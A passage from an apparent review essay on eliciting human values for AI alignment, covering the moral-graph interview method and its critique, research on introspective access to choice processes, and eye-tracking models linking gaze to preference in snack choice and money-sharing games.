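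She accepts the card on the condition that it apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assures her that the card wouldn't guide its interactions with all users. But her value went into the shared graph, which is meant to guide a model that serves everyone. The interview shows that a card may record a language model's interpretation of someone's answers more than the answers themselves, though one interview can't show how often this happens.

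The interview format also limits what researchers can learn from the cards about a person's attention. The question about an admired person doesn't concern the participant's own attention. Few participants are likely to have had much practice advising a stranger about an abortion, so many were probably describing what a good adviser would notice. Developers may well want that information, but it is still a stated answer, with the same weaknesses as a rating. Klingefjord and colleagues did not compare the cards with where participants looked or what they chose afterwards.

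### Stories about becoming wiser

A collection of cards doesn't determine which one a chatbot should follow. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging, because people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn. They rely instead on two ideas about how values fit together. Taylor describes an epistemic gain as a move from one view to another that corrects an error or an omission. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a more comprehensive value as one that a person can use to balance two others, for instance to decide when to put honesty before tact. On this basis, they call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there.

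Since people find that comparison hard to make in the abstract, GPT-4 groups cards that might improve on one another and writes stories in which someone moves from one to another. In one story, the narrator believed that discipline was the key to success but felt exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading about it without having to force anything, and concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Each participant read three such stories beside the cards and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator had become wiser. A majority of yes answers creates a link from discipline to curiosity for that context.

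To find the winning values, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of a card $v$ is

$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of cards, the sum runs over every card $u$ with a link to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of links that leave $u$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D each have one incoming link, so a count of links would leave them tied. PageRank gives A 1.85 times B's score and D 2.57 times, because A passes on part of what it received from B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, and then following the referrals.

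D therefore gains from the judgements of people who compared only A and B. This is reasonable if wisdom is transitive, so that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues think their data support this over a single step, but they call for more research on longer chains.

The stories are a more serious problem. The prompts have GPT-4 work out what both values were really about and what the move clarified, so every story presents the change as progress. A participant who answers yes may only be agreeing that this narrator, who was miserable before and happy afterwards, learned something. A useful control would be a story that reverses the change, with someone drifting between enthusiasms until a daily routine lets her finish something. If participants called that narrator wiser too, the link would reflect the storytelling more than the values.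 Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test and acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that real accounts from users' conversations could eventually replace the generated stories.

The same doubt applies to the graph's coherence. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is wiser than the one before it and the first is wiser than the last. This could be because Americans share an understanding of moral growth, or much of it could be due to GPT-4, which chose the cards to pair and would have produced a consistent graph if it tended to favour the same direction each time.

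### What the trial found

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% reached a values card. Software merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values and 100 links. When a new card matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fit. Afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

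Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. Participants whose opening message a language model classified as ideological felt just as well represented as the rest. The researchers also showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. In an appendix, they describe the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant could accept the position as fair and still prefer their own value.

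The researchers compared the moral graph with Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project from the AI company Anthropic. Members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot through an online platform, Pol.is. The popular rules went into a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses to judge answers during training. Some rules, such as "The AI should be fun," were too vague to give any guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Pol.is exercises of their own with 300 people each, one on Anthropic's original question and one on the abortion scenario. The moral graph's participants gave higher ratings than the Pol.is participants on every survey question relevant to legitimacy.

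The two groups had different experiences, though. One voted on short statements from strangers, while the other had a private conversation with a chatbot that thanked them for their thoughts and summarised what they said. This might leave people feeling heard however their answers were used. To separate the effect of the interview from that of the graph, researchers could interview both groups and build the graph from only one group's answers. Participants were also rating a procedure, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that full legitimacy would also depend on what the public thinks of models that follow the graph.

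Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this to show that the cards generalise, and some probably do, since a card about helping someone reflect could suit both a worried parent and a pregnant girl. But the percentages would also match if participants couldn't tell which cards fitted. The test included no deliberately unsuitable cards, so it couldn't show whether people would reject them. The software also selected cards similar to the participant's own, so people may mostly have been recognising their own concerns.

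Even on the favourable reading, the result is awkward for the theory. Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging partly because they think values depend heavily on context. If cards from a question about rioters' weapons suit an abortion question just as well as cards written for it, context may matter less than they think.

The evidence that the graph finds expertise is also limited, since it so far covers only one value in one scenario. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of those interviews (22%). As more people's judgements came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the graph can promote the values of experienced people without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts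 are, which would be an attractive property for a public process.

### Whether people know what drives their choices

The interviews depend on people being able to say what they attend to. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), concluded that people often can't report what influenced their judgements and behaviour. When asked for reasons, they may rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a response instead of a memory of what did. Their answers can still be right, but only when the real cause is a plausible one.

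Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people's attitudes changed without their noticing. In one, volunteers agreed to a second round of painful electric shocks after hearing either a good reason for it or a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better in the second round and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as though the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree with what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion.

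This challenges one of the main arguments for attentional policies. Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to find it hard to fabricate a policy, because only someone who regularly lives by a value learns what it involves attending to. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, a person can describe what a kind adviser would notice by drawing on common knowledge about kindness, even if she has never advised anyone that way and sincerely believes she has.

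Recent experiments on everyday choices are more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the weights separately from the choices. In the basic model, a home's value is

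$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the home's level on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives it. Other versions of the model allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. For each person, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones.

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Leaving out people who relied on a single attribute lowered these figures only slightly. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

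Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them for guessing that participant's weights accurately. These observers could use common knowledge and infer the weights from the choices, but they couldn't introspect. Their guesses had average correlations with the weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Common knowledge and inference therefore reveal a lot about a person's weights, but people seem to know something more about their own choices. That extra knowledge could still come from memories or beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked.

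These findings make it less likely that people's answers to the interview chatbot are pure invention, but the task was much easier than the interview. Participants had just made 100 choices and had been told to pay attention to how they made them. The attributes appeared in a table, so participants didn't have to come up with a criterion or decide whether it mattered for its own sake. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know or reveal their biases, and advice about an abortion is closer to that kind of choice than to renting a home.

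The weight a person gives a factor also differs from the attention she gives it. She might check the rent of every home but never let it decide her choice, so rent would get much of her attention and almost no weight. The experiments tested whether people know what influences their choices, but did not test whether they know what they look at or think about.

Accuracy varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. So the fact that 89.1% of the moral graph's participants felt well represented is weak evidence that their cards were accurate. Results may also depend on the kind of choice. In a student thesis with 471 participants, Farber (2026) reports limited awareness of the attributes behind food choices. But each person made only 27 choices among foods with nine attributes, and Morris and colleagues found in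 simulations that they needed about 100 choices to estimate a person's weights well.

Better interviewing might improve people's reports. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) built on experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures and asked people to explain a choice they hadn't made. In about 80% of those cases, people gave reasons and never noticed the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an expert interview after some of the choices. The interviewer helped people recall making the choice and describe what they had seen and felt, and steered them away from justifying it. After these interviews, people detected the swap 80% of the time.

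The interview took place while the picture lay face down, so people had time to recall the chosen face before they saw the substitute. They may just have remembered the face better, which wouldn't show that they knew why they had chosen it. Still, the result supports asking people about a particular occasion, as the moral graph's chatbot does when it asks for a personal story.

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that such guidance could work because people may overlook their own mental processes only when their attention is elsewhere, as in the gorilla experiment. If so, they could learn to notice some of these processes, though they start out very bad at noticing them. Morris describes the existing evidence as only suggestive and notes that a guided interview often takes more than half an hour to cover a single moment of experience. The moral graph's participants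 had about 15 minutes for the whole process, including the stories, with a chatbot as their guide.

Researchers could test the cards much as Morris and colleagues tested reported weights. After the interview, participants would choose between many pairs of chatbot answers that differed on the criteria from their own card and other people's. If a person's card predicted her choices better than a stranger's card did, it would capture something particular to her. This test would show whether the cards contain more than common knowledge about good advice, though it would not solve the criterion problem.

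### From chatbots to institutions

Edelman and Lowe have since extended the idea with Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the critique of preferences described earlier, and more than 20 other researchers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning an AI system with the company that runs it isn't enough, because the company's goals may conflict with what people value. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement data in a recommendation system, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. Full-stack alignment would align AI systems and these institutions with people's values at the same time.

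Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value and keep some record of the reasons behind it. A ranking falls short of this, and so does a plain sentence, which may express a value, a slogan or a passing fad. Attentional policies are one of their main examples. If a user wants to live healthily, an assistant that used these policies might ask whether she cares about vitality and the joy of movement, rather than optimise her test results. They also imagine intermediaries that negotiate with companies for large groups of consumers and pay according to how much the service helps those consumers flourish, and AI representatives that negotiate over infrastructure faster than human regulators could.

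Such uses would demand much more of the measurement than a survey does. If payments depended on what people say they care about, companies would gain by influencing what they say, and Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open problems. Their paper develops the theory but adds no new trial of the interviews. It also presents the earlier results more favourably than the published transcript does. Edelman and colleagues write that people who at first cited the Bible against abortion attended, on reflection, to things like trusted mentors and the girl's own relationship with faith and conscience. The woman in the transcript also began by citing the Bible, but she ended with a card about adhering to religious beliefs and asked that it apply only to Christians.

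Training a model on a moral graph would still use much of the usual process, such as ratings and reward models. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, people or a language model would look up the top value for the context and rate how well each answer follows it. In the second, a model would write an answer for each relevant value, and the graph's ranking would determine which answers a reward model should prefer. Raters using the first method would not have to say which answer they like, but they would have to judge whether an answer reflects attention to the right things.

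In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users would prefer it. A year later, Edelman and colleagues reported no results from such a model and still listed as an open question whether attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse.

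## Snack choices and the model linking gaze to value

Eye tracking doesn't depend on people's ability to report what they attend to. Much of what researchers know about looking and choosing comes from experiments with snacks, which people can rate, choose and eat in one session. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) reports the experiment that most later work builds on and proposes a model of how looking at a snack affects the choice.

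Researchers in this field call the rating a person gives a snack its "value", though it is a preference. Snacks should be an easy case, because there are only two options and the researchers have each person's ratings to compare with the gaze data.

### Hungry students and seventy snacks

The participants were 39 students at the California Institute of Technology who regularly ate snacks such as potato chips and candy bars and had agreed not to eat for three hours beforehand. They rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the experiment. They then made 100 choices between pairs of foods, taking as long as they wanted, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. Krajbich and colleagues left out foods with negative ratings and mostly paired foods whose ratings differed by five points or less. Afterwards the students had to stay for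 half an hour and could eat only the food they had chosen in one randomly selected trial, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The students picked the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time, and their gaze was related to their choices in ways the ratings did not explain. They usually chose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other one. The longer they looked at one snack in total compared with the other, the more likely they were to choose it, even after Krajbich and colleagues corrected for the ratings. Students who tended to look left first also tended to choose the left snack (a correlation of 0.38), although the computer assigned the snacks to sides at random.

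Single looks, however, revealed very little about liking. The first look was no more likely to go to the higher-rated snack than to the other. Looks in the middle of a trial lasted about 6 milliseconds longer for each extra point in the snack's rating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They lasted about 34 milliseconds less for each point of difference between the two snacks' ratings, so a long look was a better sign of a hard choice than of a well-liked snack.

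### The model

The model extends the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. A running total, $x_t$, measures how far the evidence favours the left snack at time $t$. It starts at 0, and the person chooses left if it reaches +1 or right if it reaches −1.

In the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM), the total changes at a rate that depends on where she is looking. While she looks at the left snack,

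$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d\,(r_{\text{left}} - \theta\, r_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

and while she looks at the right one,

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d\,(\theta\, r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The two $r$ terms are her ratings of the snacks, and $d$ sets how fast evidence builds up. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, drawn again every millisecond, which is why she sometimes chooses the snack she rated lower. The middle part of each equation is the drift, or the average change per step.

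The remaining term, $\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the rating of whichever snack she isn't looking at. If $\theta$ were 1, it wouldn't matter where she looked, and if it were 0, the other snack's rating would count as 0 until she looked back at it. Krajbich and colleagues estimated $\theta$ from half of the trials and tested the model on the other half. The best value for the whole group was 0.3, which cuts the other snack's rating by 70%, and it fitted significantly better than either extreme. When they fitted the model to each student separately, the average was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had a value below 1.

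The model assumes a pattern of gaze rather than explaining it. The first look goes to one of the snacks by chance, later looks alternate between them, and the length of each look is drawn from the recorded data according to how hard the choice is. So gaze affects choice in the model, but liking one snack more doesn't attract gaze to it.

### A liking that does not exist

Suppose a student rates both snacks 5, and $\theta$ is 0.3. While she looks left, the drift is $5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 3.5$ times $d$ towards the left snack. While she looks right, it is the same amount towards the right. If the left snack has a brighter wrapper and gets 60% of her looking time, the average drift is

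$$0.6 \times 3.5d - 0.4 \times 3.5d = 0.7d$$

towards the left.

If she looked at both snacks for equal time, only a difference in ratings could produce an average drift. A gap of $\Delta$ points would produce $\frac{1 + 0.3}{2}\, d\,\Delta = 0.65\,d\,\Delta$, so a gap of about 1.1 points would match the effect of the wrapper. An observer who recorded her choices but ignored her gaze would conclude that she liked the left snack about a point more, when she likes them equally.

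The other fitted values, $d = 0.0002$ per millisecond and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, determine the size of the error in her choices. With an average drift of $0.7d$, she would choose the left snack about 67% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula used in chatbot training would convert that percentage into a score 0.7 higher for the left snack. Collecting more of her choices with the same wrapper wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge on the wrong number.

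For any two snacks with the same rating $r$, if the left one gets a share $g$ of the looking time, the average drift is

$$d\,r\,(1-\theta)(2g-1)$$

The false liking therefore grows with the rating. With the same 60% share, two snacks rated 10 would appear to differ by about 2.2 points. A weaker discount shrinks the gap. With the average individual value of 0.52, the gap in the original example would be about 0.6 points. If the student disliked both snacks, $r$ would be negative, and looking longer at one would make her less likely to choose it.

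### Which way causation runs

If the aDDM is right, an observer who infers value from choices should correct for how long people looked at each option. Choosing the left snack after looking mostly at it is weaker evidence of liking it than choosing it after looking mostly at the other snack. But if people look longer at things because they already like them, a long look is extra evidence of liking, and the correction would discard some of that evidence.

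Krajbich and colleagues thought that looking probably affected choice, but said their data alone couldn't establish this. They tried one model in which the influence ran the other way, with people looking longer at whichever snack the evidence currently favoured. It could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by producing more looks per trial than the students made.

An earlier proposal was that gaze and preference affect each other. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* (Stewart, Hermens and Matthews, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people judged which of two faces was more attractive. As each trial went on, people became steadily more likely to be looking at the face they would choose. Shimojo and colleagues called this the gaze cascade and explained it as a feedback loop, in which people look more at what they like and come to like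 it more by looking. When they made people turn their eyes to one face more often, preferences shifted towards it by about 10%. Showing one face for longer without eye movement had no such effect.

However, a cascade can appear without a feedback loop. Mullett and Stewart simulated choosers whose eyes moved at random and who gathered evidence faster for whatever they were looking at. Such a chooser stops when one option is far enough ahead, usually after a run of looks at that option. When the trials are aligned by the moment of choice, gaze therefore appears to shift towards the chosen option just before the choice, even though the eyes moved at random.

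Experiments that control what people look at are better evidence of causation. In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel showed people two foods in alternation, one for three times as long as the other, and then asked them to choose. Stewart and colleagues report that people were about 10% more likely to choose a food when it was shown for longer. As the equations imply, longer exposure made people less likely to choose foods they disliked, such as tinned meat and baby food.

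*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined the studies that manipulated attention to favour one option in a choice between two. If attention made no difference, people would choose the favoured option half the time.

| What the experimenters controlled | How often people chose the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure time | 54.1% | 52.3–56.0% |
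| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8–54.7% |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7–51.6% |

Only the first two of the three effects are statistically significant. Correcting for a small amount of publication bias lowered the estimates slightly. An earlier conference version from 2020 covered 18 published and unpublished articles and estimated the overall figure at 53.3%.

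These numbers are closer to the result for foods than they appear, because Armel and colleagues compared how often people chose a food after long and after short exposure. A gap of 10 points between those two means that people chose the longer-shown food about 55% of the time. The aDDM predicts a much larger effect. If two snacks are both rated 5 and a person spends three quarters of the looking time on one of them, the model with the parameters fitted in 2010 predicts that they will choose that snack about 85% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the foods and rating scales differed and being shown a picture isn't the same as choosing to look at it. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the link between gaze and choice in free viewing comes from something other than gaze influencing choice. Gaze does still influence choice, and other researchers have tried to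 use its timing to steer people's answers to moral questions.

In *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* (Krajbich, Mitsumasu and colleagues, 2021), 45 people rated snacks and then received magnetic brain stimulation. For 23 of them, it inhibited the right frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements and attention. The other 22 received it at a control site. In the control group, looking time predicted choice more strongly when both snacks were well liked, as the aDDM implies. Inhibiting the frontal eye field removed this difference without measurably changing how long people looked at each snack. The region therefore seems to affect how strongly looking at a snack influences choice, as well as where people look. The stimulation might instead have disturbed eye movements made after deciding, but that wouldn't readily explain why the effect was limited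 to well-liked snacks.

### Eyes that follow a decision already made

In July 2026, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen reported in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* that the aDDM failed two tests on existing data. Krajbich had led the original study.

The first test is whether people are more likely to choose the last snack they looked at when both snacks are good, as the equations predict. When a student moves her eyes from the right snack to the left, the drift changes by $d(1-\theta)(r_{\text{left}} + r_{\text{right}})$, which is twice as much for two snacks rated 8 as for two rated 4. In four datasets, including the one from 2010, the link between the last look and the choice either weakened or did not change significantly as the ratings rose.

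The second test concerns choices that go against a person's own ratings. If a student picks a snack she rated 3 over one she rated 5, the aDDM implies that she probably looked at the lower-rated snack for much of the trial, because the higher-rated one would usually be chosen even without extra looking time. The chosen snack's lead in looking time should therefore be larger when people choose against their ratings than when they follow them. Zylberberg and colleagues checked this in seven datasets from six studies and found no significant difference in any of them.

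Ratings are imperfect, and some choices that seem to contradict them may reflect what the person wanted at that moment. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a version of the aDDM in which the snacks' worth varied randomly from trial to trial, and it did no better. They leave open the possibility that people compare features such as saltiness or how filling a snack is, and that different pairs bring different features to mind. A choice could then contradict the overall ratings and still fit the features the person was thinking about.

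They propose an alternative, the post-decision-gaze model, in which looking has no effect on choosing. The evidence again builds up to a barrier, but its drift depends only on the ratings:

$$\text{drift} = \kappa\,(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}), \qquad \text{noise variance} = 1 + \gamma\,(r_{\text{left}} + r_{\text{right}})$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how strongly a difference in ratings drives the decision, and $\gamma$ sets how much noisier the evidence becomes as the snacks get better. When the total reaches a barrier, the person has decided but hasn't yet pressed a key. If she isn't already looking at the chosen snack, her eyes move to it after about 0.35 seconds on average. She usually takes longer than that to press the key, and her eyes stay on the snack, so she is probably looking at it when she does.

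This accounts for several findings. People tend to choose the last snack they looked at because the last look often comes after the choice. In each trial the eyes jump to the chosen snack, but at a different time before the key press, so averaging many trials produces the smooth rise of the gaze cascade. The delay between deciding and looking doesn't depend on the ratings, so the model also passes both tests that the aDDM failed.

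The model reproduces the cascade partly because Zylberberg and colleagues chose its eye-movement delay to match the size of the gaze effects in the data. They had first fitted the model to choices and response times without using gaze. The delay they chose, 0.35 seconds, is also long compared with the delay in monkeys that report simple judgements with their eyes, where the movement follows the decision signal in the brain by only about a tenth of a second. Changing the model's delay altered the size of the gaze effects but not their overall pattern.

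The model also implies that gaze should keep shifting to the chosen snack after the key press, since on some trials the eyes move later than the finger. Most participants did look at the chosen snack more in the 200 milliseconds after the press than in the 200 before it. In many of these experiments the rejected snack disappears at the key press, so people may have learned to look away from it in advance. A model in which gaze only feeds into the decision does not by itself explain looks that come after the decision.

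The post-decision-gaze model does not explain two findings. The difference in total looking time predicts choice better in the real data than in the model. In trials with two or three looks, though not in those with four or five, people were also more likely to choose the first snack they looked at when that first look was longer. The model cannot produce this link when the first look ended before the decision. The link could arise because looking at a snack makes people more likely to choose it, or because people look longer at snacks they like.

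Neither model fully describes how people choose a snack, and combining them didn't solve the problem. When Zylberberg and colleagues added late eye movements to the aDDM, it described the last look better but still wrongly predicted a larger gaze lead for choices that went against the ratings. The aDDM's equations directly explain why people choose faster between two good snacks than between two mediocre ones, while the newer model needs the added assumption about noise to do so.

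### Looking longer at the snack they reject

In nearly all of these experiments, people were trying to pick the snack they liked more, so looking at the better snack meant looking at the one they were about to select. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, separated the two. They asked 31 hungry people to bid money for snacks and then to choose between pairs. In some trials people indicated which snack they would prefer to eat, and in others which one they would prefer not to eat. Both kinds of trial involved the same decision, since rejecting one of two snacks means keeping the other.

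People looked longer at the snack they had bid more for when choosing what to eat, and at the one they had bid less for when choosing what to reject. In both cases, looking longer at a snack predicted that they would select it. Longer looking was therefore a sign of liking only when people were choosing what to eat.

Sepulveda and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that didn't involve preferences. They showed 32 other people two circles of dots and asked which had more or, in some blocks, which had fewer. People looked longer at the fuller circle when asked for more dots and at the emptier one when asked for fewer. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, had already fitted the aDDM to judgements about which of two tilted lines was closer to a target angle. They estimated $\theta$ at 0.36, close to the figure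 for snacks. These judgements don't depend on taste, so the discount on whatever a person isn't looking at seems to be a general feature of comparing two things.

Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that their account could explain the reversal, because people look at the snack they have decided to select, even when the task is to select the one they will reject. But Sepulveda and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the last two looks of each trial, and looking time still predicted which snack people would select. They also found that people's gaze favoured neither snack at first, then moved towards the one that fitted the instruction. The goal therefore seems to affect where people look while they are still deciding, as well as afterwards.

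One proposed explanation is that people tend to look where another glance is most likely to change their choice. Suppose someone has glanced once at each of ten snacks and can take one more look. If she has to pick the best, another glance at one of the two she likes most so far could change her choice, but a glance at the ninth-best is very unlikely to. If she has to throw one out, the most useful glance is at one of the bottom two. With only two snacks, it makes no difference which one she checks, but people may carry over the habit from choices with more options, where it helps.

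Some evidence suggests that liking affects gaze whatever the goal. Stewart and colleagues describe research by Schotter and colleagues, who also compared decisions about what people liked and disliked. Early in a trial, people looked longer at the pictures they liked, even when asked to pick the one they disliked. Later, they looked more often at the picture they were going to pick. If this holds generally, early looks are better evidence of liking than later ones. Sepulveda and colleagues' results suggest that the goal does matter. In their experiment, looks in the middle of a trial lasted longer on the better snack when people were choosing what to eat, but not when they were choosing what to reject.

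### What a long look can mean

A long look could also mean that the person is unsure. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* (Li and Ma, 2021) proposes that looking at a snack makes people surer of how much they would enjoy it, which makes it more attractive because people tend to avoid options they are unsure about. This model fitted the 2010 data better than the original aDDM, but not as well as a version of the aDDM in which people need less evidence as time passes. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) calculated that an efficient chooser should look at options that seem good but whose worth is still uncertain. A snack that someone has loved for years might get only a glance, because she has nothing left to find out about it. The same could be true of the values a person is surest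 of. Zylberberg and colleagues found that the Callaway model fails the same two tests as the aDDM, so its details are in doubt.

Layout also affects where people look. In the 2010 experiment, 74% of first looks went to the left, whatever was there. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (Orquin, Lahm and Stojić, 2021) combined 122 results on eye movements during decisions and found that visual factors, such as an option's size, position and salience, guide gaze about as much as preferences and other mental factors do, or more. An observer could remove some of this influence by randomizing positions and giving every option the same design, which is easy in a laboratory but difficult on a shop shelf or a web page.

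The experiments on rejecting snacks and counting dots also support an implication of Wu's account of attention, that an observer has to know the task to infer values from attention. The patient who prefers Dr. Osei to Dr. Lind will probably spend longer on Osei's profile if she is choosing whom to see, but longer on Lind's if her clinic asks which doctor to take off her list, even though her opinion of them is the same in both cases.

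The observer would also have to be wary of the last look before a choice. It is among the best predictors of choice in these experiments, so a system built to predict choices would learn to rely on it. But if Zylberberg and colleagues are right, much of its predictive power comes from people looking at an option they have already decided on. To that extent, the last look would reveal the choice a moment early but add no information beyond the choice itself. High accuracy in predicting choices from gaze is therefore weak evidence that gaze reveals a liking the choices don't.

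Where people look before deciding could in principle reveal preferences that their ratings miss, but these studies weren't designed to test that. They treat the ratings as the true measure of how much people like each snack, so any disagreement between gaze and ratings is counted as a bias. The rating could sometimes be wrong instead. For example, a student might rate a rice cake highly because she thinks she ought to like it, but keep looking at the chocolate. To test whether her gaze reflected her preferences better than her rating did, researchers would need a later measure that is independent of both, such as which snack she eats when both are in her kitchen for a month.

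## Gaze in money-sharing and honesty games

Concern for other people is much closer to what most people would call a value than a liking for chocolate is, because someone who has it usually cares about others for their own sake. Researchers measure it with games in which participants divide money with a stranger, so being generous costs them money. Participants may also give out of habit or to look good to the experimenter. Eye tracking doesn't seem to add much to the pressure to look good. In *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, people who could share ten dollars gave about as much with the tracker on as without it.

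### Scoring concern for others

Social value orientation (SVO) is a score for how much weight a person gives to others' payoffs relative to her own. A common way to measure it is the SVO Slider Measure, which Murphy and colleagues published in 2011. The participant makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing money between herself and an anonymous other person. Her score is an angle:

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average payoff to the other} - 50}{\text{average payoff to herself} - 50}\right)$$

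If she keeps 90 on average and gives the other person 55, she scores about 7 degrees. If she keeps 80 and gives 70, she scores about 34. Researchers usually call people above roughly 22 degrees prosocial and everyone below that proself. A clearly negative score means she gave up money to leave the other person with less.

The angle doesn't show why a person made those choices. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may pick the even split and score the same as someone who wants the other person to do well. In *The impact of inequality on social value orientation*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the traditional measure with a version that controlled for inequality. They concluded from 65 students' choices that the traditional measure may make people look more prosocial than they are. If gaze could distinguish these two kinds of people, it would provide information that the score doesn't.

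### Who looks at the other person's payoff

Fiedler, Glöckner and colleagues (2013), in *Social value orientation and information search in social dilemmas*, tracked people's eyes as they allocated money in one experiment and played public good games in another. In these games, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers recorded how long people took, how many fixations they made, how much of the information they inspected, how much attention they gave to others' payoffs, and how often their gaze moved to or from those payoffs. All five measures rose gradually as people's social value orientation moved away from pure selfishness. The researchers took this to mean that people differ by degrees in the weight they give to others, since distinct types of decision-maker should have produced a jump.

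However, competitive people, who want others to get less, also looked more at others' payoffs than selfish people did, and the increase was similar to that for people who want others to get more. Gaze can show that someone cares about another person's payoff without showing whether she wants it to be high or low. A few of her choices would show which.

*Decision Processes in Prosocial vs. Proself Individuals* (Maeda and Hashimoto, 2026) tracked the gaze of 123 Japanese students, 82 prosocial and 41 proself, as they completed the slider measure. Both groups looked longer at their own payoffs than at the other person's, but the prosocial students looked at the other person's payoffs longer than the proself students did, by 0.65 standard deviations. With that difference, a randomly chosen prosocial student would look longer at those payoffs than a randomly chosen proself student about 68% of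 the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But the prosocial students also looked longer at their own payoffs, by 0.45 standard deviations, so much of the difference was more thorough reading. The part specific to the other person's payoffs was statistically significant but small (a partial η² of 0.04, or about 4% of the relevant variation). Maeda and Hashimoto recorded gaze during the same six choices that determined the scores. A student who only wants the most money for herself can read one set of numbers and stop, while one who cares about both payoffs has to read both. The gaze data may therefore describe how the students reached answers that the researchers already had.

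Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, measured SVO and gaze in separate tasks. Their 1,850 participants first completed the slider measure, then made 58 decisions between a selfish and a prosocial option while their webcams tracked their eyes. More prosocial participants again took longer and inspected more. A person one standard deviation more prosocial made about two extra fixations per decision, on top of roughly 40. But the share of attention participants gave to others' payoffs did not rise with their SVO, although Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup had predicted in advance that it would.

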